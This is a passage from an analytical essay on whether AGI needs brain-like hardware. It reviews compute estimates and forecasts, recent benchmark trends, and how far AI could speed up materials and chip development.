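Other people expect AGI on ordinary chips but superintelligence only on new hardware. In one online exchange, a commenter predicted powerful but narrow AGIs within the decade, but thought AI that could outthink all of humanity would take another one to two hundred years because it would need exotic hardware. A second commenter predicted superintelligence in 10 to 30 years, arguing that current chips could already achieve it if they used more energy. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as superintelligence, since the second commenter meant a system 2 to 10 times as intelligent as a person. Neither calculated what kind of hardware a given level of intelligence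 would need.

### Counting operations instead of wires

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used several methods to estimate how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do what the human brain can do. The method he trusted most multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second by the number of operations needed to imitate each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

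The B200 accelerator described at the start does about 4.5 × 10^15 simple operations a second, which exceeds Carlsmith's central figure. However, he assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, and says real machines would have to meet those requirements separately. His estimate therefore leaves out memory and data movement, which cortex-like hardware is supposed to improve. He cites a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its connection strengths. Its creator didn't have that much, so the computer regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

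Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the estimate to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Her "biological anchors" are guesses at how much computation it takes to train such an AI. One is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, and another is the computation all animal brains did during evolution. She compared these with the computing power that developers could afford each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her model includes spending, the price of computation and better algorithms, but not wiring.

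Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checked the model against actual trends. Cotra had expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but algorithms improved threefold a year, not by the 30% she assumed. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the total growth needed is about a trillionfold, which would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. A version of the model updated with the newer numbers predicts AGI in 2030.

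So the model's largest known error was about software, and it made the forecast too late. If Cotra was also wrong to ignore wiring, that error would have made the forecast earlier, but the comparison gives no evidence of it.

### How much does a brain remember?

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The estimate assumes that researchers already know the right algorithm and have spent a few years making it efficient.

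He starts from Carlsmith's method and settles on 10^14 operations a second, slightly more than the card can do. He thinks this is generous, because running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the parts that normally run it. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

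Memory is the more doubtful part of his argument. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, about what it would hold after recording 100 bits a second for 25 years. The card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75% estimate, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Even with enough memory, reading it all at the same speed would take a tenth of a second.

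Storing one byte for every synapse in the cortex would take 90,000 to 290,000 gigabytes, at least 900 times Byrnes's revised limit. Jacob Cannell, whose memristor forecast appeared earlier, thinks AGI would need about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, which is within the range of 450 to 1,500 accelerators calculated at the start. Byrnes lists Cannell's view among the more likely ways he could be wrong.

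Language models are evidence for the smaller figure, at least for facts, because models that take up less than a terabyte store more facts than any person does. But nobody knows how much memory human skills and judgement need, and the brain may need a synapse for a calculation even if that synapse stores almost no new information.

### Is the brain the wrong yardstick?

Yudkowsky rejects all these comparisons. A brain uses 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy so differently that equal consumption is no basis for a forecast, and he expects the same to be true of computation. He argues that AGI will need less computing power as researchers learn more about how to build it, but that nobody can plot how fast the knowledge grows or the requirement falls.

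He also argues that a well-designed AI should need less computation than a brain. Few neurons fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel where a chip could work in sequence. One fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by handling their tasks in turn, but adding slow machines doesn't speed up a task in which each step needs the result of the last. Neuromorphic systems already use this speed advantage to carry the signals of thousands of connections over one wire.

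If Yudkowsky is right, the cortex's wiring is an equally poor guide to what AI needs. Its three-dimensional layout may compensate for slow signals, a problem that chips don't have.

Carl Shulman replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that hardware still deserves the most attention because it has driven more of AI's progress than human research effort has. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano compared old and new chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have made the 1995 winner far more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. But the old programs could hardly reach 2015 standards on any amount of hardware, so whether hardware or software mattered more depends on which year's performance is the target.

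In Astral Codex Ten's figures, computing power accounts for slightly more than half of the recent growth and algorithms for the rest. That supports both Shulman's claim that hardware matters and Yudkowsky's claim that better knowledge quickly reduces the computing power needed. Neither finding suggests that the hardware must resemble a cortex.

### When hardware decides the cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, fall between these two camps. They expect impressive AI on conventional chips, but doubt that it will soon be cheap. Their forecast is about AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming that any others it depends on are already met.

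| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots become common | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
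| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" includes two probabilities that depend on hardware. It gives a 16% chance that running AI equivalent to a human will cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that production of chips and power will scale up massively. For the 16%, it estimates that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, about 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. A factor of 1,000 comes from a study that needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce one real neuron's behaviour. Another factor of 100 comes from counting every moment when a neuron could fire, not just when it does. On Nvidia H100s at $2.50 an hour each, matching the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

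They expect chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective by 2043, and give less than a 1% chance that something better will replace the transistor by then. AGI would therefore be cheap only if it needed much less computation than a brain. Because nobody knows how much it will need, they spread their estimate evenly over ten orders of magnitude, centred on their figure for the brain.

That centre is probably too high. A neuron's behaviour may be hard to copy even if not all of its details are useful, as in the calculator example. Moving the whole range down 100,000-fold, so that it centres near Carlsmith's figure, raises the 16% to about 66%, but raises the final probability only from 0.4% to 1.6%. Even if both hardware conditions were certain, the final probability would be 5.4%. Most people who strongly disagree with the conclusion must therefore also disagree about learning, robots,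 regulation or war.

They agree that a much more efficient kind of computer, such as cortex-like hardware, would make AGI cheaper, but they think it will arrive too late to affect their forecast. If they are right, when AGI arrives would depend on software that makes such hardware unnecessary.

### What conventional chips have done

Leading AI models still run on conventional digital chips, mostly flat logic with stacked memory beside it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. It scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The scores are meaningful only relative to others on the index and don't represent a share of human ability, but the rise shows that flat chips haven't yet stopped developers from making more capable models.

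METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), also from METR, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

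METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The tasks are also mostly about software, with clearly scorable results, and an AI that fails half the time isn't a dependable employee. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled mental work in general needs cortical wiring.

They also suggest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders overestimated the computation needed for at least some of that work. A rack of 72 B200s does about 3 × 10^17 simple operations a second at its peak, which is at most a three-hundredth of the pair's lower figure for one brain. Such racks commonly serve many users at once.

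Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain does 10^23 to 10^25 operations in its first 30 years, and argues that networks trained with this much computation already have much, but not all, of human ability. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020. The match is closer than one would expect if the brain did 100,000 times as much computation as estimated, though it may be a coincidence, as Yudkowsky would say.

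### Checking Dettmers's dates

The claim that GPUs' performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is wrong if taken literally. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare Nvidia's eight-GPU systems from 2017, 2020 and 2023 at inflation-adjusted prices. Operations per dollar rose about eightfold over the six years. A factor of about two comes from counting the newer chips' ability to skip zeros, which ordinary models rarely use, so the real gain was about fourfold.

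Dettmers's claim about the source of the gains is better supported. Transistors per dollar doubled between 2017 and 2020, then stopped improving. From Nvidia's V100 of 2017 to its B200 of 2024, 16-bit arithmetic became about 18 times as fast, while memory became only about nine times as fast.

He also wrote that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. The B200 does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100, a modest gain. But the B200 came out before his essay, so this gain doesn't show whether he was right about later chips.

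His limit of one or two years on scaling runs out between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. There is no sign of a plateau so far. The index score of the best model rose by about 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or 16 points a year. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5, the rate was nearer 12 points a year, which gives some support to his remark that scaling in 2025 was unimpressive. But the index can't separate the effects of more computing power and better training methods, so he could be right that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains even if progress continues for years.

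The prediction that rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027 is also still open, and testing it would require a measure of what counts as a gain. His 2020 estimate that capability could increase a hundredfold before reaching a limit is vaguer. If he meant effective computing power, which grew 10.7-fold a year, it passed that limit in about two years, but the limit hasn't been passed if he meant the arithmetic speed of one chip. The quantum predictions aren't due until 2035.

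### What faster progress leaves open

Benchmark scores don't measure energy use. Training a model for three months on a cluster that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much energy as 60,000 human brains use in 20 years. Millions of people can then share the trained model, so the difference is smaller than it looks, but hardware as efficient as the brain would still save a great deal of electricity.

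Another gap is learning from **little data**. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), perhaps a thousand times as much language as a person meets by the age of 20. But if sight and touch count as data, people take in more than GPT-3 did. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the senses deliver 5 × 10^16 bits to the brain over 30 years, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-3's training text.

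AI has improved at unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether players can work out the rules of new interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The result doesn't show how much earlier training the model needed to reach that score.

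Cortex-like wiring might matter for learning. Byrnes suggests that the cortex has far more synapses than its settled knowledge requires because it keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. If this is how people learn from few examples, dense connections would help most while an AI is learning, and the finished model could then be compressed to run on ordinary chips. This is still a guess about the brain. It also concerns the number of connections, which a machine built from flat chips can store if it has enough memory.

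**Robots** have tighter power limits than data centres. If none of its energy went to moving the robot, a two-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 1,000-watt accelerator for two hours or a 20-watt processor for 100 hours. A robot can send its harder problems to a data centre if it has a good connection and can wait for the answer. Dettmers thinks the greater obstacle is the cost of collecting data in the physical world, which better wiring would solve only if it reduced the amount of data needed.

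**Running cost** depends on how much memory a mind needs and whether it can share that memory. If an AI needs as many stored values as the cortex has synapses, and an accelerator costs an assumed $4 an hour, one mind would cost $1,800 to $6,000 an hour. A thousand identical copies could share the same stored values, so each would cost $2 to $6 an hour. But if every copy learned while working by changing its own synapses, the copies would soon differ and could no longer share. Cortex-like hardware would have its clearest economic advantage in that case. If Byrnes's 100 gigabytes is enough, though, a single accelerator could hold an individual mind for $4 an hour.

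## Could AI shorten the development time?

The earlier estimates of 27 years for five manufacturing changes made in parallel, and 66 years for five made in sequence, assume that research continues at its historical pace. AI could speed up research, but probably not equally at every stage. Researchers have to propose a material, make a sample, turn it into a factory process and prove that the product lasts, and then a company has to build the factories. AI has helped most visibly with proposing materials, which is rarely the slowest stage.

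### Proposing a material

Chemists judge whether an unknown crystal could exist by calculating its energy. If other compounds of the same elements have less energy in total, the crystal tends to break down into them. The standard method, density functional theory, is too slow to check every possible crystal. Google DeepMind trained a model, GNoME, on existing results, used it to pick promising candidates, and ran the full calculation only on those. In November 2023 the company announced 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable, and said this was equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

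Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, picked ten compounds at random from the list of stable compounds and found that each had a known relative. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful.

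The calculations also describe crystals only at absolute zero, with each element in its own fixed positions. At the temperatures where chemists make crystals, similar elements often swap places, and the disordered crystal may be a material chemists already know. A 2025 feature in Nature describes a model, trained on measured crystals, which predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. That is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound, but GNoME didn't save those researchers any time, because they made the compounds without using its predictions.

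Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly so. Six formed a predicted structure, and only three of those had not been reported before. The team also had a model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave about 14 of the compounds a better than even chance of disorder, and none of these formed as predicted, compared with six of the other 20. A quick check with this model could therefore have saved much laboratory work. Chemical knowledge helps even more. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that kept to one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted.

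AI models also have trouble with new kinds of crystal structure. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe one they discovered by experiment in a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin. Neither of the two leading generative models they tested reproduced it, although it consists of two familiar building blocks stacked together.

Finding more candidate crystals may not matter much for cortex-like hardware, because it wouldn't fix the problems with materials that are already well known. Variation, faults and processing difficulties hold back ruthenium, carbon nanotubes and hafnium zirconium oxide.

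### Making a sample

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. A model trained on published recipes generates the first recipes to try. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, another algorithm proposes a different route. The team originally reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

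In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new and that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ones. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later lowered the count to 36 of 57 and explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, told Nature that making a disordered version of a predicted compound normally counts as a success.

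The paper's claim about speed holds up better than its claim about novelty. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. But the lab heated its samples for only four hours, and 11 of the 17 failed targets reacted too slowly. The researchers later made two of those 11 by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it to a higher temperature. Di Gianluca's team kept its annealed samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Robots can run many furnaces at once, but they can't shorten a week-long anneal.

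Algorithms can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories in which machine learning chooses each experiment and found that they typically needed a sixth as many experiments as a reference strategy. The reference strategy may not be one a skilled engineer would use, so the gain over current practice may be smaller. The advantage tends to grow with the number of settings, which is encouraging for chipmaking because it involves many settings. With ten possible values per setting, four settings give 10,000 combinations and eight give 100 million.

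Chips need thin films instead of powders, and thin-film research is less fully automated. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system that grows films of gallium oxide, analyses them and chooses the next growth conditions by itself, but a person still has to carry each sample from the growth machine to the measuring instrument.

### Finding a factory process

Chipmakers use atomic layer deposition to coat deep holes evenly. The machine lets in one gas, clears it out, lets in a second gas and clears that out. To tune the process, engineers look for the shortest time for each of these four steps that still coats the whole surface. *Tuning of Atomic Layer Deposition Pulse Time through Physics-Informed Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) calls the usual trial and error a bottleneck and proposes machine learning to reduce it. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with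 materials synthesis tools* (2026) sets out tests of whether language models can choose the chemicals, operate the machine and optimise the timing.

The best comparison of engineers and algorithms comes from Lam Research, an American chip equipment maker. In 2023, its researchers had both play a game in which they tuned a simulated plasma etching process to meet a target, paying for every trial. An experienced engineer reached the target for $105,000, while an algorithm working alone needed $739,000, according to slides from Lam Research. The cheapest method, in which the engineer did the early work and then handed over to an algorithm, cost $52,000. Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers* quotes the study's explanation that people do better at the start, while algorithms are far more cost-efficient close to the target.

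Because the players paid for each trial, halving the cost meant running roughly half as many trials. On real wafers, that would save waiting time as well as labour. However, the game covered only one etching step, and *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* describes the simulation as "not precisely predictive". The algorithms were also ordinary statistical optimisers, which were weak at the start. A current language model that knows the etching literature might do better there, though the experiment can't show that. Lam Research said in *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) that it was bringing the lessons into its own development work.

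Chip companies already use AI in design and in factories. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, said in early 2023 that customers had used its AI tool on 100 commercial designs. Nvidia said that its cuLitho software could prepare a lithography mask overnight instead of in two weeks, and TSMC began adopting it in 2024. According to Nvidia, most of that gain came from moving the calculations to GPUs, and AI methods then roughly doubled the speed. In factories, machine learning sorts images of defects, predicts measurements from a machine's sensors and adjusts the settings for the next wafer. These tools help engineers keep an existing process on target. Companies rarely publish how long a new process took with and without AI tools, so the overall time saved is hard to estimate.

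### Proving reliability and building factories

There is little evidence that AI has shortened reliability testing for new chip materials, but it has sped up battery testing, which is a promising precedent. In 2020, Peter Attia and colleagues looked for fast-charging methods that wouldn't wear batteries out. A model predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charging cycles, so the team didn't have to run every battery until it failed. The search took 16 days, compared with an estimated 500 or more without early predictions.

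The model first had to be trained on data from batteries that had run to the end of their lives. A new synapse device or a bonded stack would need its own full-length tests before anyone could trust shorter ones. It might also fail in ways that don't show up early. Even so, the second and third versions of a device could go through testing much faster than the first.

AI has helped least with building factories. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Software can improve the plans and the schedule, but concrete has to set, and the most complex machines can take more than a year to arrive. Saving a lot of time would probably require robots that can do construction and assembly.

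### How much faster could the whole process go?

Suppose waiting takes up a share *w* of the total time, and AI removes 90% of the thinking time but none of the waiting. The speed-up is

1 / (*w* + 0.1 × (1 − *w*))

Development goes about 3.6 times as fast if waiting makes up 20% of the total, but only about 1.6 times as fast if waiting makes up 60%. Even if thinking took no time, the speed-up couldn't exceed 5 times in the first case or 1.7 times in the second.

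This calculation is too pessimistic if AI also reduces the number of experiments, as the last two rows of the table assume. In the final row, the number of experiments falls to a sixth, the median reduction among the laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, but the time for ageing tests, deliveries and construction stays fixed.

| Assumption | Speed-up | Five changes in parallel | Five changes in sequence |
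|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 1 | 27 years | 66 years |
| 20% waiting, none removed | 3.6 | 8 years | 18 years |
| 60% waiting, none removed | 1.6 | 17 years | 42 years |
| 60% waiting, half removed | 2.9 | 9 years | 22 years |
| 40% experiments cut to a sixth, 20% fixed waiting | 3.3 | 8 years | 20 years |

Investors expect more. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a reason to be optimistic because it led Periodic Labs' $300 million founding round, argues in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that slow, human-led experiments have been the bottleneck and that removing it could restart Moore's law. MIT News quotes the journalist David Rotman's more careful judgement that AI-driven laboratories could shorten discovery "from decades to a few years or less" if they succeed. Discovery is only the first step, though, and Periodic Labs and its competitors haven't yet put a new material into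 a leading-edge chip.

A better argument for large acceleration is that cheap expert labour would let companies try several approaches at once. Suppose they pursue three independent routes to each of the five changes and use whichever finishes first. If each route's duration is again a random draw from the seven historical times, the average time for one change falls from 13 years to about 6. Even if no experiment runs faster, the five changes then take 29 years instead of 66 in sequence, or 10 years instead of 27 in parallel. Better simulation would also help by ruling out bad routes before anyone makes a wafer.

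However, these routes wouldn't be fully independent. Three kinds of synapse device might all have to wait for the same bonding machine, and development of all three would stall if nobody wanted to buy the finished stack. Lack of a customer delayed hybrid bonding for years, separately from the time spent thinking or waiting for wafers. AI could help indirectly by lowering development costs enough for a smaller market to cover them.

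AI might shorten development only a little, because some steps have to happen one after another. Ten successive wafer runs of three months each take two and a half years, however quickly the team thinks and however many variations it tries in each run. Accurate simulation can replace some runs. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, doubt that data-driven AI can manage this alone, because materials science has too little data and synthesis is too complex. There is even less data on tall stacks, because nobody has built one.

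### Three feedback loops

AI that speeds up research could also speed up its own development. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three ways this could happen. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

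They expect the shortest lags in software, because developers can use a better algorithm on the chips they already have. Improved chips take longer, since a factory has to make them. Production has the longest lag because the factories and their equipment have to be built first.

Cortex-like hardware falls between the last two. It is a new chip technology, but existing factories couldn't make it from a new design alone, because it would need new bonding machines, new materials and probably new production lines. Even a perfect design would therefore face some of the production loop's delays. Meanwhile, the software loop would keep improving AI on conventional chips.

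### What if advanced AI comes first?

If human-level AI needs cortex-like hardware, only weaker AI can help develop that hardware. But recent progress makes it plausible that advanced AI will arrive on conventional chips before cortex-like hardware exists. That AI may then develop the hardware, in which case the historical development times would apply only until the AI arrived.

For example, suppose the five changes, made one after another, would take 66 years at the historical pace, from 2026 to 2092, and AI that can do most of the engineering arrives in 2036. If AI made the work 3.6 times faster, the remaining 56 years of work would take about 16 years and finish in 2052. If it made the work 1.6 times faster, they would take about 36 years and finish in 2072.

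By then, companies might not want the hardware for intelligence, but they might still build it to save energy or to run many AIs that each learn separately. They could also use the same cheap engineering labour to improve flat chips and the software that runs on them, which would bring returns sooner and could remove much of the demand for an 80-tier stack.
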